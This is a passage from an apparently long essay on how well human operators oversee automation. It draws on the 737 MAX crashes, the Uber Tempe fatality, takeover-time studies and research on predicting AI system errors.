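These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had taken "immediately" to mean a correct response within four seconds, with one second to recognize the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. The stabilizer would reach the full 2.5 degrees in only about nine seconds.

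The four-second figure comes from FAA guidance that tells test pilots to wait before they start to recover from a fault, because they know which fault is coming and what to do about it. Manufacturers seem to have used this waiting period to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond, even though airline pilots don't expect a fault. The panel found no studies supporting the figure, and it traced the three-second part to guidance from the 1960s, when crews monitored their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

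The assumption also affected the hardware. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing assessed how pilots would react and did not rate the failure as dangerous enough to require backup features such as a second sensor. Boeing's confidence in the pilots thus helped justify a design that made it more likely they would have to intervene.

### Tests without the alarms

Boeing tested the response in an engineering simulator. Engineers moved the simulated stabilizer at the rate MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which would also have set off the stick shaker (which vibrates the column to warn of a stall) and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to the stabilizer's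 movement, regardless of the cause. Pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the 2016 redesign, and Boeing left the classification unchanged.

One early simulator test went badly even without the extra alarms. In November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about two pilots who had faced a runaway stabilizer during a tightening turn. One, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and found the condition "catastrophic." The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough" and raise the hazard rating.

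The accidents began in an ordinary climb, unlike this test, but the test was still a warning about relying on a four-second reaction. Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing wrote in six internal documents that four seconds was the "typical" reaction time and that a reaction slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic. If the email describes all the pilots tested, only one of the two had the "typical" reaction time. The House Transportation Committee found no sign that anyone at Boeing had told the FAA about the slow reaction, though no specific rule required them to.

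Boeing employees also discussed repeated activation. In June 2016, a test pilot had trouble trimming because MCAS kept counteracting the pilot's inputs. One engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim, but did not consider this a safety issue. Meeting participants concluded that a faulty sensor required no redesign because other systems would also be reacting. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activation "no worse than" a single activation. That judgment was recorded in an email but not in the formal certification records.

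The FAA was poorly placed to challenge any of this. It had delegated approval of the relevant safety assessments to Boeing, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the agency had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. Pilots knew even less about MCAS. On the day in March 2016 when Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, an FAA official who hadn't heard of the change agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the flight manual.

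### What the crews faced

On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off and continued for most of the flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The crew reasonably treated this as an airspeed problem, and the first officer spent about a minute looking for the right checklist.

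MCAS then activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. Each time, the captain trimmed the nose back up, usually for three to seven seconds. Meanwhile, the first officer read from the airspeed checklist and answered air traffic controllers, who kept assigning new headings. Neither pilot began the runaway stabilizer procedure. About a minute before the crash, the captain handed over control. The first officer's trim inputs lasted only one to four seconds, too short to counteract MCAS, and the force on the column rose from 65 to 93 pounds (about 42 kilograms). By then the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

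The failure did not look much like the *continuous* nose-down movement that Boeing had assumed pilots would identify as a runaway. MCAS moved the stabilizer for ten seconds at most, stopped when the pilots trimmed, and started again five seconds later. The trim switches seemed to work, so the captain had some reason to keep using them. Repeated activations also made the failure much worse than a single one. The House Transportation Committee cites simulator tests by Indonesian investigators in which two activations, with no correction by the pilot, made the control column too heavy to move.

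The Ethiopian crew came closer to the expected response. Shortly after takeoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one, and the stick shaker and several alerts came on. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain reversed only part of this with trim, and MCAS then activated again. He fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, used them.

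This stopped MCAS, but it also disconnected the electric trim, which was the easiest way to bring the nose back up. The crew had to keep pulling on the column. They still had the hand wheel, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that turning it takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further it is out of trim. The engines had stayed near takeoff power, so the aircraft was flying fast. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

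The order of the steps therefore mattered. Using the electric trim to level the aircraft before cutting the power would have left it manageable, but a crew that cut the power first could face forces it might not overcome. The panel recommended that the FAA make sure the procedure sufficiently emphasized trimming first, and consider what happens when a crew gets the order wrong.

### Would better pilots have saved the aircraft?

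Several investigators partly blamed the crews. The Ethiopian authorities' final report blamed the second crash solely on Boeing, but American and French investigators objected, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that "appropriate crew management of the event," using existing procedures, would have allowed the crew to recover. The French agency's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* lists inappropriate crew actions alongside the activation of MCAS.

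Indonesian investigators also found a combination of pilot errors, poor maintenance, and flaws in design and certification, according to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019). The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists, among the contributing factors, weaknesses in aircraft handling and checklist use that had already shown up in the crew's training.

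The best evidence for this view is the flight before the Lion Air crash. A different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor and landed safely. After countering several MCAS commands, they noticed the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. The problem returned almost at once when the captain switched the motor back on, so the captain turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. On flight 610, which crashed, the captain also kept the aircraft flying for six minutes. Both accident flights were probably survivable, at least until their last few minutes.

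But Boeing's analysis depended on ordinary crews responding correctly almost every time. The NTSB found that the responses on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, differed from what Boeing had assumed. The surviving crew took several activations to work out what was happening, and then turned the faulty function back on. They also had the help of a third pilot riding in the cockpit, which most crews lack.

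Three flights are a small sample, but they are enough to rule out near-perfect reliability. If a missed response would be catastrophic, a "major" rating requires a success rate of 0.9999. At that rate, if the three flights were independent, the chance of two or more failures would be about 3 in 100 million. Two failures would be unsurprising only among about 20,000 activations, and it is hard to believe that so many went unreported.

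It's harder to say how much training would have helped. The Lion Air crews could not have trained for a function that their manuals left out. The Ethiopian crew had more information, since the NTSB points out that Boeing had sent details of MCAS to all 737 MAX operators four months before the crash. But Aviation Week notes that pilots got only written instructions and no formal training. The instructions may have helped the Ethiopian pilots diagnose the problem, since they found the right switches. Practice in a simulator might also have taught them to trim first and reduce power. Nobody tested that before the accident, so the record doesn't show whether proper training would have saved them.

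The NTSB's two positions are compatible because a pilot can make a serious mistake that the designers should have expected some pilots to make. Its comments on the Ethiopian crash address what that crew could have done, while its 2019 report is about what a manufacturer may assume about crews in general. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasized that the 2019 report did not analyze the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*.

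### What changed afterwards

CBS News reported that Boeing has acknowledged its assumptions about pilot response time were wrong. The redesigned aircraft relies less on the pilots. The FAA's (2021) review of the changes treated MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as separate safety issues. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. Its stabilizer movements are limited so that pilots can still control the aircraft with the column. The FAA also required simulator training, but the design changes do more for safety because they prevent most of the emergencies that the training covers.

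In its 2019 report, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA that extended beyond the 737 MAX. It said that when manufacturers of any large passenger aircraft assume pilots will respond to a failure immediately and correctly, they should consider every alert that could accompany that failure. It also said the FAA should develop tested methods for checking such assumptions and then write them into its rules, and that cockpit systems should help pilots see which problem to deal with first. The Joint Authorities Technical Review added that manufacturers should justify a response time for each failure, taking account of surprise and everything else happening in the cockpit.

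Congress included several of these ideas in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The act required the FAA to write rules under which safety assessments of significant design changes must consider "realistic pilot response times." Manufacturers would also have to give the agency the data and assumptions behind each assessment. The FAA must now review and validate the underlying assumptions about human behavior before it delegates safety findings on critical design features to a manufacturer. Manufacturers must also disclose details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, a requirement that would have covered MCAS.

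The act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliner designs after December 27, 2022 unless their alerting systems help crews prioritize. Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10, two more versions that Boeing had not finished certifying by that date. In exchange, it required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data across the MAX family, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Silencing those warnings would have removed one of the distractions that all three crews faced.

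In August 2024, the FAA revised section 1309 and its guidance on safety assessments. The revision brought the US rule closer to the European one and set stricter requirements for hidden faults that become dangerous when something else fails. It did not replace the four-second assumption with a new figure, and the act does not specify how to establish that a response time is realistic. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that there was no method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. The NTSB thought in 2019 that better methods probably existed, but that certification did not yet require manufacturers to use them.

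## How well do people catch failures in automation they understand?

The 737 MAX crashes give a one-sided picture of how pilots handle malfunctions, because investigators rarely study flights that end normally. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a study for the FAA, reported that pilots regularly face malfunctions on ordinary flights. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) found that pilots manage these malfunctions successfully. The working group was less confident about failures that have no checklist or only a partly fitting one, where pilots may not know the system well enough to work out a response.

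These findings don't provide a value for R, the share of dangerous failures that operators keep from becoming accidents. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that crews must be handling nearly all ordinary malfunctions well. But many of those malfunctions are probably easy to handle, so a high average success rate wouldn't show how well crews handle the hard ones.

Qantas flight 72 was a hard case among the five accidents that Chandra and colleagues reviewed. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight control computers had an algorithm to filter out such spikes, but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011) found that it could fail when spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. The computers twice pushed the nose down. The first command lasted less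 than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The captain recovered the aircraft, flew it by hand through repeated false stall and overspeed warnings, and landed at Learmonth about 50 minutes later.

The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours, so the crew could not have practiced for it. They had advantages over the MAX crews because the aircraft was high and each nose-down command ended by itself. Chandra and colleagues concluded from the five accidents that experienced crews made well-timed, effective decisions and that time pressure made responses worse. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they called their observations somewhat speculative and the FAA had chosen the five cases.

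### One pilot at the controls

Removing one pilot is another way to judge what pilots contribute. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed long-haul flights on which one pilot handles part of the cruise while the other sleeps. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined whether this would be as safe as keeping two pilots on duty. They surveyed a large number of European pilots and ran two simulator experiments with solo shifts of up to 150 minutes.

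The two experiments gave mixed results. In one, lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower, and crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo shift. However, few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. Eighty percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo shift, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. In the other experiment, a lone pilot dealing with a sick passenger initially chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the error only after the second pilot returned.

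The second pilot is difficult to replace with equipment. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Waking the other pilot is an imperfect backup, because grogginess can impair judgment for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

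Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate equivalent safety with one pilot at the controls. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), EASA decided that it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend single-pilot operations on large airliners. These findings don't prove that the idea is dangerous, particularly since manufacturers gave the researchers no details of some of the equipment they planned to use. The study supports relying on a crew, whose members watch each other and check each other's decisions. It gives much less reason to rely on one person watching reliable automation for hours, which is the usual position of someone supervising a self-driving car.

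### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this position is so difficult. The paper is five pages long and mostly concerns industrial plants. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate a process partly because they consider operators unreliable. They can't automate everything, so operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails.
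2. People monitor badly when little happens. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch an almost unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm could do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
3. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, including knowledge of how the process behaves. The first supervisors of automated plants had learned these skills by controlling plants manually. Their successors would not have that background.
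4. It also requires knowing what the process is doing at that moment. People who control a plant by hand build up this knowledge as they work, while a supervisor may have to build it up after the emergency has begun.
5. Emergencies call for unusual actions, so the person taking over should be more skilled and less busy than normal. An operator who has only been monitoring is likely to be out of practice and suddenly overloaded.
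6. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

None of this implies that automation makes a system more dangerous overall. In the formula f × (1 − R), better automation lowers f, the rate of dangerous failures, but may also lower R. Suppose engineers cut failures from ten per million hours to one, and R falls from 0.99 to 0.9 because operators are bored and out of practice. The accident rate stays at 0.1 per million hours, because the decline in human performance cancels the tenfold improvement in the machine. If R falls only to 0.95, accidents are halved. The net effect therefore depends on how far R falls, which can't be determined from Bainbridge's argument.

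### Attention, awareness and skill

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured over-reliance in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency."* Volunteers did two tasks by hand in a simple flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught about a third of the misses when the automation's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. People whose only task was to monitor the gauges caught nearly all the misses, so the volunteers could evidently see the faults but were attending to something else.

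"Complacency" is a slightly unfair name for this. If a machine is right 999 times out of 1,000, nearly every check of its work finds no error, so a busy operator has good reason to spend the time elsewhere. But then nobody is watching when the machine fails. Telling operators to be more careful doesn't change the incentive to skip checks, because they keep seeing the machine work correctly.

Loss of awareness is a separate problem, because a person can look at the right display and still not understand what it means. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions under five conditions, ranging from fully manual, through advice from and shared control with an expert system, to full automation. The expert system then failed, and people had to decide unaided.

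People who had been using full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked manually. They had perceived the basic facts about as well but understood them less well. Intermediate levels of control did less harm. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it. If so, better displays or stricter instructions to pay attention may help less than letting operators make some of the decisions.

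At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018), Endsley said decades of research have shown that as automation becomes more extensive and more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to know and less able to take over.

The best-known support for this is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), which combined 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing what to do.

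The lumberjack effect may be weaker among professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. In a published reply, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) argued that the study did not properly test how people cope when automation fails. The objection seems reasonable, since the effect is specifically about failure. But it also means that the effect's size remains uncertain among trained operators, the group for whom safety analysts need an estimate.

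Research on skill loss also complicates Bainbridge's account. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general, in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), cited an FAA estimate that pilots use automation for 90 percent of flight time, and reported that experts doubted whether pilots get enough practice flying manually. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group had already found weaknesses in how pilots recover from stalls, manage the aircraft's energy and handle the aircraft after the automation returns control to them.

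Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' instrument scanning and physical control were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing instrument failures. Pilots who said they kept thinking about the flight while the automation flew tended to do better. These results suggest that an extra hour of hand-flying could restore scanning and control without improving the thinking skills, which had declined further and matter more.

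### Why the average takeover time is the wrong figure

Researchers have most often measured takeover time in driving simulators, where an automated car asks a distracted driver to take control and they time the driver's first effective action. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 129 such studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. The studies' mean times averaged about 2.7 seconds and ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers were slower when they held a device or were doing something visual, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

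If designers allow drivers three seconds to take over because the average is 2.7, many drivers will not have enough time. A safe limit must account for slow drivers, and an average doesn't show how slow they are. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control in situations that were not urgent, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. They recommended that designers use the range of times instead of the mean or median. Because these drivers had no reason to rush, 25.7 seconds overstates how long most people would need in an emergency, but it shows how much longer the slowest drivers can take than a typical driver.

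Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.35 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of slow responses. The time within which a given share of drivers respond is then exp(0.88 + 0.47z) seconds, where z is the matching point on the standard normal curve (1.28 for 90 percent).

| Share of drivers who respond in time | Time they must have |
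|---|---|
| 59 percent | 2.7 seconds (the average) |
| 90 percent, the threshold for controllability class C2 | 4.4 seconds |
| 99 percent, the threshold for class C1 | 7.2 seconds |
| 99.99 percent, as in the aviation example | 14 seconds |

With these figures, if a car allowed drivers only the average time to respond, about 41 percent would respond too late. The car would have to allow nearly three times the average to claim the highest credit that ISO 26262 gives drivers.

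Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that every driver eventually responds. If 2 percent are asleep or never notice the request, no time allowance will be long enough for 99 percent to respond. Averages that include only the drivers who responded leave out the most important cases. Simulator studies may also miss these cases, because volunteers are unlikely to fall asleep.

Recovering control also takes longer than making a first response. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after resuming control. Most of these experiments measure time from an alert. If the automation doesn't detect its own failure, it gives no alert, and the total also includes the time a person takes to notice the problem.

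### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber required the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road with hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, but the operator was streaming a television show on a phone.

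The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash using the car's data and footage from an inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down toward the phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
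| 4.2 | Reclassifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Registers an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers a bicycle fully in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
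| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Car hits the woman at 39 mph | |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software was brittle because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and because it discarded an object's past positions each time it changed the object's classification. It therefore repeatedly lost the record of the woman's movement across the road. Operators could have anticipated this failure, since they had trained for jaywalkers and told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

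Uber deliberately built in the one-second braking delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The worry was reasonable, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the 18 months or so before the crash. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision entirely once the delay ended, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

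Uber's design relied on the operator to act during that second, but the operator did not know about the delay. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's data, the car was about 22 meters from the point of impact when the delay began. At the grip police measured, a car braking fully from 43 mph stops in about 21 meters. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so if the car had started braking when the delay began, it would probably still have hit the woman, but much more slowly.

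The NTSB considered it likely that an attentive operator would have saved her. An attentive driver would normally have been able to see the woman as the car left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that braking hard within 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. That limit seems too strict. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the car's full braking time of 2.1 seconds from the time to impact, but a car that brakes to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at a steady speed. The car was 243 feet away and needed about 70 feet to stop, so the driver had 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds at 44 mph, in which to start braking.

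The average takeover time in the 2019 meta-analysis also happens to be 2.7 seconds. Someone who was already watching the road, with a foot over the brake, should usually beat that average, so the NTSB's conclusion is sound. But it doesn't justify treating the operator as near-perfect protection, because some attentive drivers would have braked a little late and still hit her, though at a lower speed.

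The actual operator responded about one second after looking up. Earlier in the trip, when the car sounded an alert because it was handing back control, the same operator took over within three seconds. Both takeover times were good, but the operator failed to notice the need to act, and this problem had been building throughout the trip. The operator spent 34 percent of the time in motion looking down, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same section of road. In the last three minutes, the operator looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

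Uber had also removed other protections. It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize between the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

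The company had reason to know that its operators were not always watching. Between April 2017 and February 2018, although it checked infrequently, it found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. The operator in the crash had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award, so the company could not have identified this person as a risk from its records.

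### Who gets the blame?

KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that after the NTSB's preliminary findings, Uber maintained that the operator, not the software, was responsible for intervening. An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. But the operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

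In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the person inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the company behind it, while the nearest operator takes the blame. Elish argues that people tend to blame the operator even when the operator had only limited control over what the machine did. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where the design and organization of the system had shaped what operators could see and do.

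Much of this fits the Tempe crash. Uber, not the operator, decided to delay braking, give no alert, disable the Volvo system and put one person in each car. At the 2018 National Academies workshop, the engineer Amy Pritchett made a related point about aviation, saying that current ways of dividing work between people and machines create a mismatch between a person's authority to act and their responsibility for the result.

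But operators do have duties, and the Uber operator neglected them. The operator could have taken control at any moment by steering or braking. The job was to watch the road, and Uber had trained the operator to do it and prohibited phones. Arizona law also forbids drivers to watch video. Elish's argument is much stronger for someone whose attention drifts after an hour of staring at an empty road, which is a limit of human ability, than for someone who chooses to start a television show. It would also be harder to ask operators to take the work seriously if nobody could ever blame them.

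The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors. It described the phone use as deliberate, but also as a typical effect of automation complacency. These descriptions are compatible because a company that employs 254 operators for months of uneventful driving can predict that some will pick up a phone, even though each operator chooses whether to do so.

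Blame makes very little difference to a safety analysis. A failure to intervene lowers R by the same amount whether the operator was lazy, exhausted or badly placed. Punishing the operator might raise R if it deterred others, but Uber had already fired people for using phones, and that didn't prevent this crash.

### Which remedies have measured benefits?

Some of the best evidence is about alerts. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a visual signal alone or no signal. *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (Cicchino, Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2017) compared police-reported crashes and found that cars with a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27 percent less often than similar cars without one. The reduction was 50 percent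 for cars that could also brake by themselves. Warnings clearly help drivers, but they leave many crashes that an automatic response could prevent, and they can't help when the system fails to recognize the hazard.

Training can reduce over-reliance if it includes failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some trainees experience occasional wrong diagnoses from an automated aid, while others were only told that the aid could be wrong. Those who had experienced the errors later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but they were no less likely to follow it when it was wrong. This is a reason to test training by whether people catch failures, since counting how often they check could make the training look more effective than it is.

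Adding a second person is a plausible remedy, but the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. Rutten and colleagues' diversion error shows how a colleague can catch a mistake, but it is a single case. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) tested professional pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* and found that two-person crews still made errors from trusting automation too much. Two people who both trust the machine may overlook the same failure. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alerted the driver and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB welcomed both changes, but nobody had measured their effect on how often operators caught failures. Uber had also cut the maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 and turned Volvo's emergency braking back on, so a better safety record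 wouldn't have shown which change was responsible.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The researchers had told the drivers about the car's limits, and reminders kept them looking ahead with their hands on the wheel. The car then approached a stationary vehicle or a large garbage bag in its lane and did not react. Twenty-one drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, and many of them had expected the car to deal with it.

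## What changes when the system's behaviour is hard to predict?

An attentive Uber test driver could have been ready for someone crossing the road outside a crosswalk, because drivers trained for this and saw it routinely. Operators can't check everything a machine does, so they rely heavily on such knowledge to decide what to check most closely. An operator who doesn't know where to expect trouble has to either watch everything equally, which is exhausting, or mostly trust the machine.

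*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) divides control of an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do, including when it will fail, and the ability to correct it when it fails. Prediction reduces the need for correction. For example, a commander who knows that a drone's cameras are unreliable in fog can keep it on the ground in fog, so operators don't have to correct it in flight.

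### Why some failures are hard to anticipate

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a machine gets right and the cases it gets wrong. An operator's mental model includes a guess about where that line runs. If the guess is wrong, the operator will accept some bad outputs and override some good ones.

Engineers can often specify the conditions in which a conventional controller will work. *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinto, 2023) explains that such a controller operates within set physical limits and accepts a fixed list of commands, so an operator can learn a rule like "don't use the autopilot above this wind speed." A system that interprets camera images and makes its own plans takes over the job of understanding its surroundings and goals, and designers can't easily set limits on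 either in advance. They therefore can't give the operator a complete list of the conditions in which the system will fail.

Failures may also follow no pattern that a person would recognize. Scharre describes a study of image-recognition networks that identified objects about as well as people did, but labeled some images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. An operator can't anticipate this kind of mistake by imagining what would confuse a person. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that systems such as language models combine superhuman performance on some tasks with brittle, often opaque failures on others. A colleague who solves a hard problem can usually solve an easier version, but it is less safe to assume this of a language model.

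Some systems also respond differently to the same input. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025), Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn distinguish this variability from instability, where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. Language models vary because their designers add randomness. Either property makes past success weaker evidence of future success. If a system fails on an input 10 percent of the time, an operator who tries that input five times has a 59 percent chance of seeing no failures.

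Larwood and colleagues imagine an air traffic controller whose AI assistant recommends a landing order and keeps changing it. The controller might start to ignore the assistant or follow its recommendations without understanding them. Both reactions seem plausible, though the example is hypothetical. In either case, the controller has stopped judging individual recommendations.

A software update can change the conditions in which a system fails after its operator has learned them. Suppose a vehicle's software makes ten errors in every 1,000 decisions, all of them in fog, and its operator catches them all by checking carefully in fog. An update cuts the errors to five, but they now occur in low sun, and an operator who still concentrates on fog may miss them all. Bansal and colleagues cite their own earlier research showing that a more accurate model can make a human-AI team perform worse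 if it introduces errors where users had learned to trust it.

Scharre points out that complex systems may behave predictably and safely under most conditions. But nobody can confidently check their behavior under all conditions, so operators are least sure what the system will do in the unusual situations where they are most likely to be needed.

### How well do people learn a machine's errors?

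Bansal and colleagues built a game to study this. Online workers watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line and decided whether each was defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer, which workers could accept, or they could press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The rule for which objects were defective was random, so workers could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

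Workers did learn when the error boundary was simple. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to reject small red circles, but kept losing money on small blue ones. They then learned to reject those too, made another mistake on a red one, and finally realized that color didn't matter. Most of this worker's mistakes came in the first 45 or so rounds.

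More complicated boundaries lowered the workers' earnings. The workers did worse when Marvin's errors fell into two unrelated groups, such as red squares and small circles, than when they fell into one, and generally did worse when the objects had more features to keep track of.

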